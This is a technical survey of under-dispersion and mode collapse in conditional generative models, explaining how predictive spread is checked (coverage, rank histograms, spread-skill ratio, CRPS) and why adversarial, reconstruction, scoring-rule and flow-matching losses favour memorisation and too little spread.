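# Mode collapse and under-dispersion in conditional generative models, and the variance penalties used against them

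## What a conditional generator is and how its predictive spread is checked

A conditional generator is a neural network that turns an input $x$ and some random noise $z$ into one possible output, written $G(x,z)$. Fresh noise gives a different output for the same input. Such networks are useful when the input does not fully determine the output. For example, a black-and-white photograph does not determine the colours of the scene, and a weather map does not determine exactly where storms will break. Ideally, the samples for one input vary as much as the real outcomes could. In practice they are often too alike, which makes any range of likely outcomes computed from them too narrow. Researchers call this failure mode collapse or under-dispersion, among other names. One family of remedies adds a term to the training loss (the quantity that training minimises) to penalise samples that are too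 alike.

### One weather map, many rainfall fields

Sagna, Lguensat and Diatta (2026), in *Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG*, built a conditional generator for the West African monsoon. The input $x$ comes from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and gives one day's temperature, humidity, wind and geopotential at three pressure levels on a grid of about 28 km, plus a coarse estimate of the rain. The output $y$ is the same day's rainfall on a grid of about 11 km, with observed values from the satellite product IMERG. Much of the rain falls from storm systems whose exact position $x$ may constrain only weakly, so many rainfall fields are compatible with the same $x$. The distribution of these fields given $x$ is the conditional distribution. A conditional generator should reproduce all of it, including the average rainfall at each place,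 how far the amount could depart from that average, how often no rain falls, and how the wet areas cluster.

A network that outputs one central estimate per map cannot do this, however accurate it is. On an average day, the best such network in the study put rain above 20 mm a day in about two areas, with a median size of 514 grid cells. The satellite data had 101 such areas and the generator's samples had 96, both with a median size of three cells. Yet judging by root-mean-square error alone would favor the central estimate, which has no spread. Its error was 8.6 mm a day, against 11.7 for a single sample, because a sample puts realistic storms in places where they did not occur.

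In principle, a generator can reproduce the conditional distribution of $Y$ given $X$ exactly. This follows from the noise-outsourcing lemma, which Chen, Guo and Shen (2026) restate in *Error Analysis of Neural-Network-Based Engression*. Under mild technical conditions, any pair of random quantities can be written as $(X,Y)=(X,G(X,\varepsilon))$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $X$. For a fixed $x$, $G(x,\varepsilon)$ then has the conditional distribution of $Y$ given $X=x$. The original lemma uses uniform noise, and *A Deep Generative Approach to Conditional Sampling* (2021) extends it to the Gaussian noise that most people use in practice. Chin, Jou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative and Nonparametric Approaches for Conditional Distribution Estimation*, interpret the noise as carrying the variability in the output that the input doesn't explain. So if a trained generator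 has too little spread, the cause is the training, the data or the particular network, not the form $G(x,z)$.

### Adversarial and sampling losses

The training data usually contain one output per input. Each day has one map and one observed rainfall field, and no more fields can be collected for that day. The generator's samples for a given map therefore have no matching set of true outcomes, and a training loss must be designed to work without one.

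An adversarial loss comes from a second network, the critic, which learns to tell generated samples from real ones while the generator learns to make the task harder. The two together form a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In the conditional version the critic receives the input along with the output. The textbook chapter *Conditional Generative Models* writes the problem as

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x,G(x,z)) + \log(1-D(x,y))\big],$$

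where $D$ is the critic's estimate of the probability that a pair is generated. The critic can catch a pair either because the output looks unreal or because it does not fit the input. In effect it compares two joint distributions, that of $(x,G(x,z))$ and that of $(x,y)$, and if those agree then so do the conditional distributions for essentially every $x$. Methods differ in how they measure the disagreement. One that Chin and colleagues review uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average log-ratio of the two densities, while *Wasserstein Generative Learning of Conditional Distribution* (2021) uses the Wasserstein distance, roughly the cost of moving the probability of one distribution onto the other. Working systems often mix in other terms. The generator of Sagna and colleagues has a Wasserstein critic, but the adversarial part enters its loss with a weight of only 0.01, next to a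 squared error on the mean of eight samples and a term that matches the heaviest rain in the domain.

A sampling loss needs no critic. For each training input one draws a few samples and computes a score directly from them and the observed output. The energy score, which Chen and colleagues analyse, has this form for $m\ge 2$ samples:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\|y-G(x,z_j)\| \;-\; \frac{1}{2m(m-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}\|G(x,z_j)-G(x,z_k)\|.$$

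The first term falls as the samples approach the observation, and the second lowers the loss when the samples lie far from each other. The energy score is a proper scoring rule: its expected value is lowest when the predicted distribution is the true one. Another sampling loss, the quantile loss, uses the noise as a quantile level $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The loss is $\tau$ times the error when the observation lies above the output and $1-\tau$ times the error when it lies below, so the best output is the value that the observation falls below with probability $\tau$. Training with a sampling loss is ordinary minimisation and does not train two networks against each other. Chen and colleagues consider the greater stability of this training its main advantage over GANs.

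Both kinds of loss have the true conditional distribution as their solution, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network. But a generator trained with either loss can still produce samples that barely vary when the data contain finitely many inputs and only one outcome for each.

### Mode collapse, under-dispersion and vanishing variability

The textbook chapter gives the example of colouring a black-and-white photograph of a shirt that comes in either teal or pink. A network that minimises squared error predicts the average of the two, which is grey and therefore wrong in either case. We can represent the colours as points on a line, where the true distribution is an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at $-2$ and $+2$, each with standard deviation 0.5. The total variance of this mixture is 4.25.

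A generator that only produces values around $+2$ shows mode collapse, meaning that it produces only one or a few of the distinct outputs possible for the condition. It is also under-dispersed, meaning that its samples, with a variance of 0.25, vary less than the true outputs. Either fault can occur without the other. A generator that kept both peaks but placed them at $-1$ and $+1$ would be under-dispersed without missing a mode. If the true distribution had three equal peaks, at $-2$, 0 and 2, a generator that dropped the middle one would miss a mode but have a larger variance than the true distribution.

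Vanishing variability is the extreme case, in which the noise has no effect and the predicted distribution is a single point. The term comes from *Generative Quantile Regression with Variability Penalty* (Wang, Shin and Bai, 2023), where it describes memorisation, in which the network returns exactly the observed output for every training input, whatever the noise. Variability can also vanish without memorisation, as in a network that always outputs "grey".

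A generator can match the true variance and still produce the wrong distribution. A Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4.25 has the same mean and variance as the shirt distribution, but 37% of its samples fall between $-1$ and $+1$, where only about 2% of the true values lie. A check or remedy that uses only the variance cannot detect this error.

The remedies mostly work through the variance or something close to it. A variance penalty is a term in the training loss that increases the loss when samples under the same condition are too alike. The name can mislead, because statisticians usually add a penalty to make an estimate smoother and less variable. Wang and colleagues point out that theirs does the reverse, by raising the loss of a generator with too little variance. Some authors reverse the sign and call the term a variance reward.

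### Checking the spread against observations

One outcome doesn't show how wide a distribution is, so nobody can check the predicted spread for a single day's map. Forecasters aim for calibration, which Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) describe in *Hierarchies of Calibration* as outcomes being indistinguishable from random draws from the predicted distributions. Its strongest form requires that, among all cases with the same forecast, the outcomes follow that forecast. This is hard to verify except for yes-or-no outcomes, so people use weaker conditions that pool many different cases. This pooling causes most of the blind spots in the usual checks.

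The most direct check is coverage, the share of new observations that fall inside a prediction interval. For each condition, the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the samples give a 95% interval, so coverage should be close to 95%. If it is well below that, the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place. Quantiles estimated from a small set of samples are poor, so the full range of the samples works better there. A new observation should fall outside the range of $M$ samples with probability $2/(M+1)$, which is 18% for the rainfall generator's ten samples a day. Sagna and colleagues found 27%, counting the places and days on which the satellite or at least one sample had a millimetre of rain or more.

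Correct coverage at one level is only weak evidence that the distribution has the right shape inside the interval. In the shirt example, the single Gaussian's 95% interval contains practically every true value, but its 50% interval contains only 11% of them. Coverage also has to be judged together with interval width, because the narrower of two forecasts with the right coverage is more useful. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) illustrates this with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round, the true distribution was a Gaussian with variance 1 and a newly drawn random mean. One forecaster knew the mean each time. Another ignored it and always issued the same broad distribution, as a generator that ignored its input $x$ would. The first forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of the outcomes with a width of 3.29, while the second's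 covered 90.7% with a width of 4.65.

The probability integral transform (PIT) checks all levels at once. It is $F(y)$, where $F$ is the predicted cumulative distribution function and $y$ is the observation, so it gives the predicted probability of an outcome no larger than $y$. If the predictions are right, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With $M$ samples in place of $F$, the rank histogram plots how often the observation has each rank among the samples, from 1 to $M+1$. Ties must be broken at random, as in the definition in *IRENE* (2026), a paper on short-range rainfall forecasts. This matters for rain because so many values are exactly zero. When the spread is too small, the observation falls below or above all the samples too often, and the histogram is U-shaped. Too much spread produces a dome, and a constant bias produces a slope.

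These readings hold only if bias is small, as *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a generative weather model, notes. If the forecasts run too high in some conditions and too low in others, the pooled ranks pile up at both ends even though the spread is right. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* warns of this, and also that an unreliable set of forecasts can produce a flat histogram. Gneiting and colleagues reproduced the second problem in a simulation: all four forecasters had nearly flat PIT histograms, but only one was correct. One of the other three was half a unit too high a third of the time, half a unit too low another third, and too wide the rest, and these errors almost cancelled when pooled. On maps, neighbouring grid points depend on each other, which makes the histogram harder to interpret and can rule out a formal test of flatness, according to *On the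 number of bins in a rank histogram* (2020).

The spread-skill ratio reduces the question to one number. It divides the scatter of the samples about their own mean by the error of that mean. Write $s^2$ for the variance of the $M$ samples in one case (computed with $M-1$ in the denominator), $\bar{y}$ for their mean, and angle brackets for an average over cases. Then

$$\text{spread-skill ratio}=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{M+1}{M}\,\langle s^2\rangle}{\langle(\bar{y}-y)^2\rangle}}.$$

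The factor $(M+1)/M$ corrects for the sampling error in the mean of $M$ samples. If the samples and the observation are independent draws from one distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the mean is $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/M$, where the first term comes from the observation and the second from the mean. Without the correction, a perfect generator would have a ratio of 0.95 with ten samples and 0.82 with two. A corrected ratio below 1 indicates under-dispersion.

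A ratio below 1 may also indicate that the predicted mean is biased. *Lost in Latent Space* (Rozet, Ohana and colleagues, 2025) describes such a ratio as "biased or under-dispersed", and a ratio of 1 as necessary but insufficient for a perfect forecast. *Mind the Residual Gap* (Kim, Dean and Soma, 2026) uses a version for unlimited samples, in which the squared ratio is the predicted variance divided by the sum of the true variance and the squared error of the predicted mean. A generator with the right variance but a mean that is off by one standard deviation therefore gets 0.71 and looks too narrow. Widening its samples enough raises the ratio to 1, but then both the mean and the spread are wrong.

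Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, constructed a less noticeable fault in forecasts with no average bias. Over many simulated days, each sample varied with variance 4 and the truth with variance 1, so the forecasts exaggerated departures from normal. They chose the covariances (3.3 between samples, 1.8 between a sample and the truth) so that the errors offset each other, which made the spread match the error and the rank histogram flat. Only a diagram comparing predicted probabilities with observed frequencies showed that the forecasts heavily over-predicted extremes. Dirkson and Buehner warn that tuning forecasts until the usual diagnostics look right can make them worse. This warning applies especially to a variance penalty whose weight is chosen to bring the ratio of spread to error to 1.

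The ratio also depends on the quantity it is computed for. For the rainfall generator, it was 0.92 at single grid cells, where the samples varied almost enough, but 0.76 for rainfall averaged over 2° by 2° boxes, where they clearly varied too little.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, combines accuracy and spread. For an output that is a single number it equals

$$\mathbb{E}|Y'-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|Y'-Y''|,$$

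where $Y'$ and $Y''$ are independent samples from the generator: the mean distance from samples to observation, minus half the mean distance between samples. This is the energy score in one dimension, so the same formula can serve as a training loss and as a check. Lower is better, and the unit is that of the observation. For a network without noise the second term is zero and the score is the absolute error, which allows a comparison between the two kinds of model. The rainfall generator had a CRPS of 2.56 mm a day, and the single-estimate network 3.41. As a proper scoring rule the CRPS cannot favour a wrong distribution over the true one on average. It does not identify the fault in a wrong one, however, and nobody could have guessed the ratio of 0.76 from the 2.56. For maps, people usually average it over grid cells. If someone shuffled the samples separately at every cell, so that no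 storm kept its shape, this average would not change, and neither would the coverage or the rank histogram computed cell by cell.

### One error under all the checks

Let the true distribution for every condition be $N(0,1)$, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the generator produce $N(0,s^2)$. The generator has the correct mean and shape, so when $s<1$ its only error is too little spread. Its 95% interval runs from $-1.96s$ to $1.96s$ and contains a fraction $2\Phi(1.96s)-1$ of the observations, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. The spread-skill ratio is $s$, and the expected CRPS is $\sqrt{2(1+s^2)/\pi}-s/\sqrt{\pi}$.

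| $s$ (also the spread-skill ratio) | Width of the nominal 95% interval | Actual coverage | PIT values below 0.1 or above 0.9 | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.92 | 95% | 20% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 67% | 52% | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 38% | 75% | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 16% | 90% | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.80 |

The fourth column measures the U shape. At $s=0.5$, the lowest and highest tenths of the PIT histogram together already hold more than half of the observations. Halving the standard deviation lowers coverage from 95% to 67% but raises the CRPS by only 8%, and in real data a slightly better or worse estimate of the mean could easily obscure a difference of that size. Small shortfalls in spread have little effect on any of these measures. At a ratio of 0.9, the nominal 95% interval still covers 92% of observations.

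## Mathematical analysis of why training losses favour too little spread

A conditional generator is trained on $n$ pairs $(x_i,y_i)$. Conditions that vary continuously practically never repeat, so each has only one observed outcome. A generator that memorises the pairs, with $G(x_i,z)=y_i$ for every $z$, therefore fits the training set perfectly. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, note that the empirical conditional distribution at each training condition is a point mass at the observed output. A generator that matches this distribution exactly has no spread there, however uncertain the outcome was. All the common losses allow this solution, but they differ in which solution has the lowest loss when the network cannot memorise.

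### What a critic can learn from single pairs

With unlimited data, an adversarial loss has the right solution. Bendel, Ahmad and Schniter (2022), in *A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems*, start from the Wasserstein distance between the true conditional distribution $P_x$ and the generator's distribution $P^G_x$, averaged over conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,W_1(P_x,P^G_x)=\sup_D\;\mathbb{E}\big[D(x,y)-D(x,G(x,z))\big].$$

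Here a high value of the critic $D$ means the pair looks real. $D$ must be 1-Lipschitz in the output, so its value can change by at most one unit when the output moves by one unit. The distance is zero only if the two distributions agree for essentially every $x$.

In training, an average over the $n$ pairs replaces the expectation. The Lipschitz condition limits how fast $D$ changes with the output but not how it changes with the condition, so an unrestricted critic can take unrelated shapes at $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its best choice at $x_i$ is $D(x_i,y)=-\|y-y_i\|$, and the loss becomes

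$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_z\|G(x_i,z)-y_i\|.$$

This is the average distance from a random sample to the observed output. It is zero for the memorising generator but positive for the true conditional distribution, because two independent draws from a distribution with any spread differ. If every conditional distribution is $N(0,1)$, the true generator has an expected loss of $2/\sqrt\pi\approx1.13$, while a generator that always returns 0 has an expected loss of 0.80.

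Real critics are networks of limited flexibility, so what they learn at one condition affects their values at similar ones. *Multiscale Generative Models* (2022) strengthens this link by penalising the critic's gradient with respect to output and condition together. On synthetic data with continuous conditions, this worked better than penalising the gradient with respect to the output alone. This penalty does not rule out memorisation, because no critic can distinguish the training pairs from a generator's exact copies of them.

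A critic that varies smoothly with the condition can also fail to detect a generator that replaces noise with irrelevant detail in $x$. Suppose that a shirt's colour is $-2$ or $+2$ with equal probability, whatever the value of $x$, which is uniform between 0 and 1. A generator ignores its noise, divides this range into stripes of width $w$ and returns $+2$ and $-2$ in alternate stripes. Each pair looks plausible and half of all the shirts have each colour, but for each $x$ the generator's distribution is a single point, at a Wasserstein distance of 2 from the true one. If the critic must be 1-Lipschitz in $x$ as well, it measures the distance between the joint distributions, which is only $w/2$, or 0.005 for $w=0.01$, because moving some pairs into the neighbouring stripe makes the two agree.

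In *Continuous Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks (cGAN) with Generator Regularization*, Zheng, Zhang and Zheng (2021) observed a similar gap. They drew 1,000 points from a ten-dimensional Gaussian and used the first eight coordinates as the condition and the last two as the output. In a training batch, the outputs of an ordinary conditional GAN were hard to tell from the real ones. But 250 samples drawn at one fixed condition deviated visibly from the true conditional distribution. They attribute this to drawing only one noise value per condition in each training step, so the critic never receives a set of samples for the same condition.

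### Why unconditional generators differ

For an unconditional generator, every training example is a possible outcome. Even if it memorises them all, it needs its noise to return $n$ different outputs. The same is largely true of generators conditioned on a class label, since each class has many examples. *Drift Flow Matching* (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that a training batch usually contains several samples for one label, whereas a complex condition often comes with a single observed pair. Unconditional GANs also suffer from mode collapse, but Bendel and colleagues consider its causes fundamentally different from those in conditional GANs.

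In experiments, diffusion models, which turn noise into an image through many small denoising steps, copied more of their training images when each condition had fewer training outputs. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023), an unconditional model trained on the 50,000 small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset produced no copies of them in 12,000 passes through the data. When each photograph had its own label, more than 65% of the samples were copies. With 5,000 photographs, raising the number of classes from one to 1,000 increased the share of copies from about 10% to over 90%, even though the classes were assigned at random and carried no information. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reports the same trend for classes formed by grouping similar CIFAR-10 images, with finer groupings leading to stronger memorisation.

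Some remedies for unconditional GANs let the discriminator compare a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones, so that it can detect a lack of variety. This does not work for conditional GANs when the batch covers a single condition, because there is only one real image for that condition. If the real batch mixes conditions, its variance is the average variance within conditions plus the variance between the conditional means. A perfect generator's samples for one condition lack the second part, so they would look too uniform next to such a batch. If the generated batch mixes conditions too, the memorising generator matches the real batch exactly, and the striped generator matches it on average.

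### The pull of reconstruction losses

Many conditional GANs add a reconstruction loss, which measures the distance between a generated sample and the observed output. It stabilises training, but it also lowers the variance. Let the true outcome for a given $x$ have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let the samples have mean $\mu_G$ and variance $s^2$. The noise is independent of the outcome, so

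$$\mathbb{E}\big(y-G(x,z)\big)^2=\sigma^2+(\mu_G-\mu)^2+s^2.$$

The first term does not depend on the generator. The other two are the squared bias and the variance of the samples, and both are zero when the generator always returns $\mu$. In *Harmonizing Maximum Likelihood with GANs for Multimodal Conditional Generation*, Lee, Ha and Kim (2019) use this decomposition to argue that the reconstruction loss and the adversarial loss conflict. The two-coloured shirts have a variance of 4.25, so a generator with the true distribution has an expected squared error of 8.5, and one that always returns grey has an expected squared error of 4.25.

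One could try to avoid this by averaging $P$ samples first and comparing only their mean with the observation. That gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big(y-\frac1P\sum_{j=1}^P G(x,z_j)\Big)^2=\sigma^2+(\mu_G-\mu)^2+\frac{s^2}{P}.$$

When the loss is computed on the average of $P$ samples, the generator's variance still increases it, but by $P$ times less. Bendel and colleagues prove for images (Proposition 3.2) that, for any finite $P$, if the generator's conditional mean and covariance can take any values, the loss is lowest at the correct mean and zero covariance. The proposition covers this loss alone, without an adversarial term. Earlier researchers had introduced the averaged loss to counter mode collapse, and their code used $P=8$. The rainfall generator of Sagna and colleagues also averages eight samples, so an eighth of the variance remains in its loss. As $P$ grows, the effect of variance on the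 loss shrinks towards zero, but the correct variance never minimises the loss.

In a complete GAN, the reconstruction loss narrows the samples only if its weight is large enough. Suppose the true distribution is $N(0,1)$, the generator produces $N(0,s^2)$, and the critic computes the exact Wasserstein distance, which is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,(1-s)$ for $s\le1$. Adding the squared error of the mean of $P$ samples, with weight $\lambda$, contributes $\lambda s^2/P$ apart from a constant. The total loss is lowest at the correct $s=1$ if $\lambda/P$ is below about 0.40, and at $s\approx0.40\,P/\lambda$ if it is higher. With one sample and $\lambda=1$, the standard deviation is 60% too small. With eight samples, it stays correct for weights up to 3.2. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the critic has access to the whole conditional distribution. With only one training output per condition,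 a very flexible critic also favours collapse to a point, as the values 0.80 and 1.13 above illustrate.

Absolute error has the same effect. For each value of $z$, the expected error $\mathbb{E}|y-G(x,z)|$ is lowest when the output is the median of $y$ given $x$, so the best generator returns the median whatever the noise. For the two-coloured shirts the median is again grey, but it is only slightly better than other outputs in the gap between the peaks, because every point well inside the gap has an expected error of almost exactly 2. A generator that reproduces the true distribution has a higher expected error, 2.28.

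Squared and absolute error both compare one sample at a time with the observation. The expected value of any such loss is an average over the noise, so always returning the single best output does at least as well as mixing several. The same holds for a GAN's generator while its critic is fixed, because the generator does best by always returning the output with the highest value of $D$, and only the critic's continual updates keep the samples apart.

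Lee and colleagues connect this analysis to pix2pix, an image translation network trained with an adversarial loss and absolute error, whose developers had found that it ignored its noise. Lee and colleagues trained a version with an added noise input and obtained convincing but almost identical images. When they removed the absolute error, training was unstable and the images were unrealistic, so the comparison does not show whether a well-trained adversarial model would have used its noise. The one-output-per-condition problem is a reason to doubt that it would have.

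### Proper scoring rules and memorisation

The CRPS and the energy score do contain a term that compares samples with each other. The quantile loss appears to lack one, but averaging it over levels produces the same term. Write the quantile loss as $\rho_\tau(u)=\tau u+\max(-u,0)$, where $u$ is the observation minus the output, and let $Q(\tau)$ be the generator's output at level $\tau$, increasing in $\tau$. If $\tau$ is uniform between 0 and 1, then $Y'=Q(\tau)$ is a random sample. The average loss has two parts:

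$$\int_0^1\rho_\tau(y-Q(\tau))\,d\tau=\Big(\frac y2-\int_0^1\tau Q(\tau)\,d\tau\Big)+\mathbb{E}\max(Y'-y,0).$$

For the first part, note that the larger of two independent samples has expected value $\int 2\tau Q(\tau)\,d\tau$, and that it also equals $\mathbb{E}Y'+\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|Y'-Y''|$. For the second, $\max(a,0)=\tfrac12(|a|+a)$. After substitution, the terms in $y$ and $\mathbb{E}Y'$ cancel, which leaves

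$$\int_0^1\rho_\tau(y-Q(\tau))\,d\tau=\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}|Y'-y|-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|Y'-Y''|\Big).$$

The bracketed term is the CRPS. A quantile generator whose output increases with its noise therefore minimises half the CRPS, so any result for one loss also applies to the other.

The energy score cannot be negative in any dimension, and neither can the CRPS, which is its one-dimensional case. By the triangle inequality, $\|Y'-Y''\|\le\|Y'-y\|+\|y-Y''\|$, and taking expectations gives $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\|Y'-Y''\|\le\mathbb{E}\|Y'-y\|$. Equality requires $y$ to lie on the line segment between almost every pair of samples. If the samples had any probability of landing near some other point, two of them would sometimes both land there, and $y$ would not lie between them. The score is therefore zero only if every sample equals $y$.

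The memorising generator is therefore the only one that reaches the lowest possible loss on the training set. Wang and colleagues observe this for the quantile loss. This is consistent with the scores being proper, because the only outcome available at a training condition is $y_i$.

The table compares three generators when every true conditional distribution is $N(0,1)$. The first returns samples from the true distribution and the second always returns 0. The third has memorised the training set, and at each new condition it returns one fixed value drawn independently from $N(0,1)$. The columns for unlimited data give the exact expected loss.

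| Loss | Training set: true distribution | Training set: always 0 | Training set: memorised | Unlimited data: true distribution | Unlimited data: always 0 | Unlimited data: memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, critic unrestricted across conditions | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| Squared error of one sample | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Squared error of the mean of eight samples | 1.13 | 1 | 0 | 1.13 | 1 | 2 |
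| Absolute error of one sample | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| CRPS | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.13 |

Memorisation has the lowest training loss in every row. If the network cannot memorise, the CRPS is lower for the true distribution than for the constant 0, even on the training set, while the Wasserstein loss with an unrestricted critic is lower for the constant 0, although this loss is correct with unlimited data. An advantage of sampling losses is that they reward too little spread only when it comes from fitting individual training outputs. The CRPS on held-out pairs can therefore reveal memorisation, whereas held-out squared error would select the generator without spread.

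Wang and colleagues argue that large networks are likely to memorise because the condition may have many components and the noise only one, so the weights on the condition easily overwhelm those on the noise. Such collapse occurs in their simulations with quantile generators.

### Flow matching and diffusion on paired data

Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, generates a sample by moving a noise vector $z$ along a learned velocity field from time $t=0$ to $t=1$. To train it, one draws a pair $(x,y)$ and noise $z$, forms the intermediate point $u=(1-t)z+ty$, and trains a network to predict the velocity $y-z$ from $u$, $t$ and $x$ by least squares. Least squares here averages the velocities at each intermediate point, not the finished outputs. With unlimited data, moving the noise along this averaged field produces the full conditional distribution.

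With finite data it does not. Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, restate the exact minimiser for an unconditional model with training points $y_1,\dots,y_n$:

$$v(u,t)=\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i(u,t)\,\frac{y_i-u}{1-t}.$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ are positive and sum to one, and the largest belongs to the training point whose scaled position $ty_i$ is nearest to $u$. Following this field produces only training points. Without a condition, the starting noise still determines which of the $n$ points appears. If each pair has its own condition, the sum at $x_i$ has only one term, $(y_i-u)/(1-t)$. The path from any starting point $z$ is then the straight line $(1-t)z+ty_i$, which ends at $y_i$. Kim and Lee give the equivalent result for diffusion. At the training conditions, flow matching therefore has the same zero-spread solution as the CRPS.

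Kim and Lee also analyse predictions at new conditions, using a model in which the output is Gaussian with a mean that depends linearly on the condition. The network has one hidden layer with fixed random weights and a trained output layer. They let the number of training pairs, the width of the network and the dimensions of the data grow in proportion so that they can compute the expected errors. Once the network is wide enough to fit the training set, widening it further improves the predicted mean at new conditions, but the variance of the predictions falls below the true value. In the limit of infinite width, the variance is zero and the mean is as accurate as that of ridge regression, a standard linear method. Kim and Lee call this "malign generalization".

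The cause is the denoising task. During training, the network receives many noisy versions of the same $y_i$ and must return $y_i$ for all of them, so it can fit perfectly only by becoming insensitive to the noisy input. In the simplified model, the same matrix controls this insensitivity at both training and new conditions. Kim and Lee point out that a general nonlinear network need not be insensitive at new conditions.

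Their experiments suggest that standard image networks often do. They trained networks of four widths on 32,768 small grey-scale portraits, with a blurred or noisy version of each portrait as the condition. Samples from wider networks varied less at new conditions. With an 8-by-8-pixel version as the condition, the samples for a new face were novel and fitted the condition, but were nearly identical to each other. In all settings but one, fewer than 0.2% of samples at new conditions were copies of training images, so a search for copies would have missed the under-dispersion.

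Kim and Lee also found that memorisation starts in smaller networks when the condition is more informative. This seems at odds with the result for random labels on CIFAR-10, which carried no information. Part of the explanation is that an informative condition leaves less of the image undetermined, so even a correct sample lies close to the training image and can count as memorised. In their idealised model of super-resolution, the effect disappears if one measures how much of the undetermined part the network has fitted.

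*Posterior Augmented Flow Matching* (Stoica, Paul and colleagues, 2026) attributes the collapse of flow models to sparse supervision, since each intermediate point has a single target although many images could satisfy the condition. The paper's method averages over several candidate targets, and its expected loss is proved equal to that of ordinary flow matching. On a finite dataset with unique conditions, an exact average would contain only the observed output, so any extra variety has to come from the choice of candidates, such as similar images or altered crops. Experiments by Bertrand and colleagues support this reading. Their unconditional models, trained directly on the exact averaged velocity with no randomness in the target, did as well as or better than models trained on the usual noisy target.

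In some flow models, the condition is the starting point rather than a separate input, and each training pair joins a fixed start to a fixed end. *Gradient Variance Reveals Failure Modes in Flow-Based Generative Models* (2025) tested such models on pairs from a dataset of portraits, shuffled so that the pairing was arbitrary. Without added noise along the path, the models still learned the shuffled pairs. Adding a small amount of noise, or using 50,000 pairs instead of 5,000, greatly reduced this.

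Lim, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?*, study forecasting with flows that start at a system's current state and end at its next state. The field that exactly minimises the training loss mixes the observed transitions, with weights that decline with distance from the current point at a rate set by a bandwidth. When the bandwidth is very small, the forecast repeats the nearest stored transition, and when it is larger, several neighbouring transitions contribute and the forecasts are smoother. Lim and colleagues caution that even the exact field does not guarantee the correct conditional distribution for a given state.

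### What limits collapse in practice

Conditional generators would be useless if training always reached the exact minimum, and limited capacity is one reason it doesn't. Bertrand and colleagues trained a network with 34 million parameters on between 10 and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, without conditions. It reproduced the exact velocity field closely for 10 images and less accurately as the number grew. With about 3,000 images or more, its samples were clearly different from the training data. The early part of the path mattered most. Following the exact field up to $t=0.4$ and the learned one after that gave almost the same result as the exact field alone, which would have produced a training image. These findings don't carry over directly to paired data, where the exact field at each training condition simply leads towards one point. A network must still store a different point for every condition,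 but the labelled CIFAR-10 experiment shows that the same kind of model can memorise far more with unique conditions than without.

Early stopping also preserves some spread. *Covariance Shrinkage via Stochastic Interpolation* (2026) describes how a sufficiently flexible flow, trained indefinitely, ends at the covariance of its training sample. If training stops earlier, the covariance lies between that of the starting noise and that of the sample. The sample covariance of a single observation is zero, so a conditional flow that stops early keeps some spread from its starting noise. This spread need not match the true one, and the stopping time has to be chosen using held-out data. Strong weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small, can have a similar effect. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, increasing the weight decay on a training set of 2,000 images reduced the share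 of generated images that were copies from 61% to 36% and then to almost zero.

Ruthotto and Treister (2026), in *Explicit Regularization for Flow Matching*, treat memorisation as a sign that the training problem is unstable. Near a training point the exact velocity is about $(y_i-u)/(1-t)$, so shifting $y_i$ by a small $\varepsilon$ changes the velocity by $\varepsilon/(1-t)$, which grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1. They prove that penalising the velocity field's derivatives of order $k$ removes the instability if $2k$ exceeds the output dimension $D$ and the training points are in general position. In their one- and two-dimensional experiments, the resulting flows generalise. For a 32-by-32 grey-scale image, however, $D$ is 1,024, so the theorem would require derivatives of order 513. The penalty also smooths over outputs, whereas data with one outcome per condition require smoothing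 over conditions.

The generator can learn the missing outcomes only from neighbouring conditions. Suppose the generator must use one distribution for a group of $k$ training conditions, and the true conditional distribution is the same throughout the group. The average CRPS is then lowest for the empirical distribution of the $k$ observed outputs, whose variance is on average $(k-1)/k$ times the true variance. This average is zero for $k=1$, half the true variance for $k=2$, and 90% of it for $k=10$. If the true mean varies within the group, that variation adds to the spread and can make it too large.

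Such groups are hard to form when the condition has many components. If 10,000 conditions are evenly spread over a unit cube, a smaller cube that contains ten of them has sides of 0.001 in one dimension, 0.50 in ten and 0.93 in a hundred. In a hundred dimensions, the ten neighbours therefore differ from each other almost as much as any ten conditions would. The problem is less severe for weather maps and photographs because their components are strongly related, but close neighbours are still rare.

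Zheng and colleagues smooth the generator across conditions by adding a penalty proportional to the average size of the gradient $\nabla_xG(x,z)$, computed at the training conditions and at points on the lines between them. If the output for each fixed $z$ changes by at most $K\|x_1-x_2\|$ between two conditions, then the Wasserstein distance between the two generated distributions has the same bound. The proof uses the same noise for both conditions, which pairs each sample at $x_1$ with a nearby sample at $x_2$.

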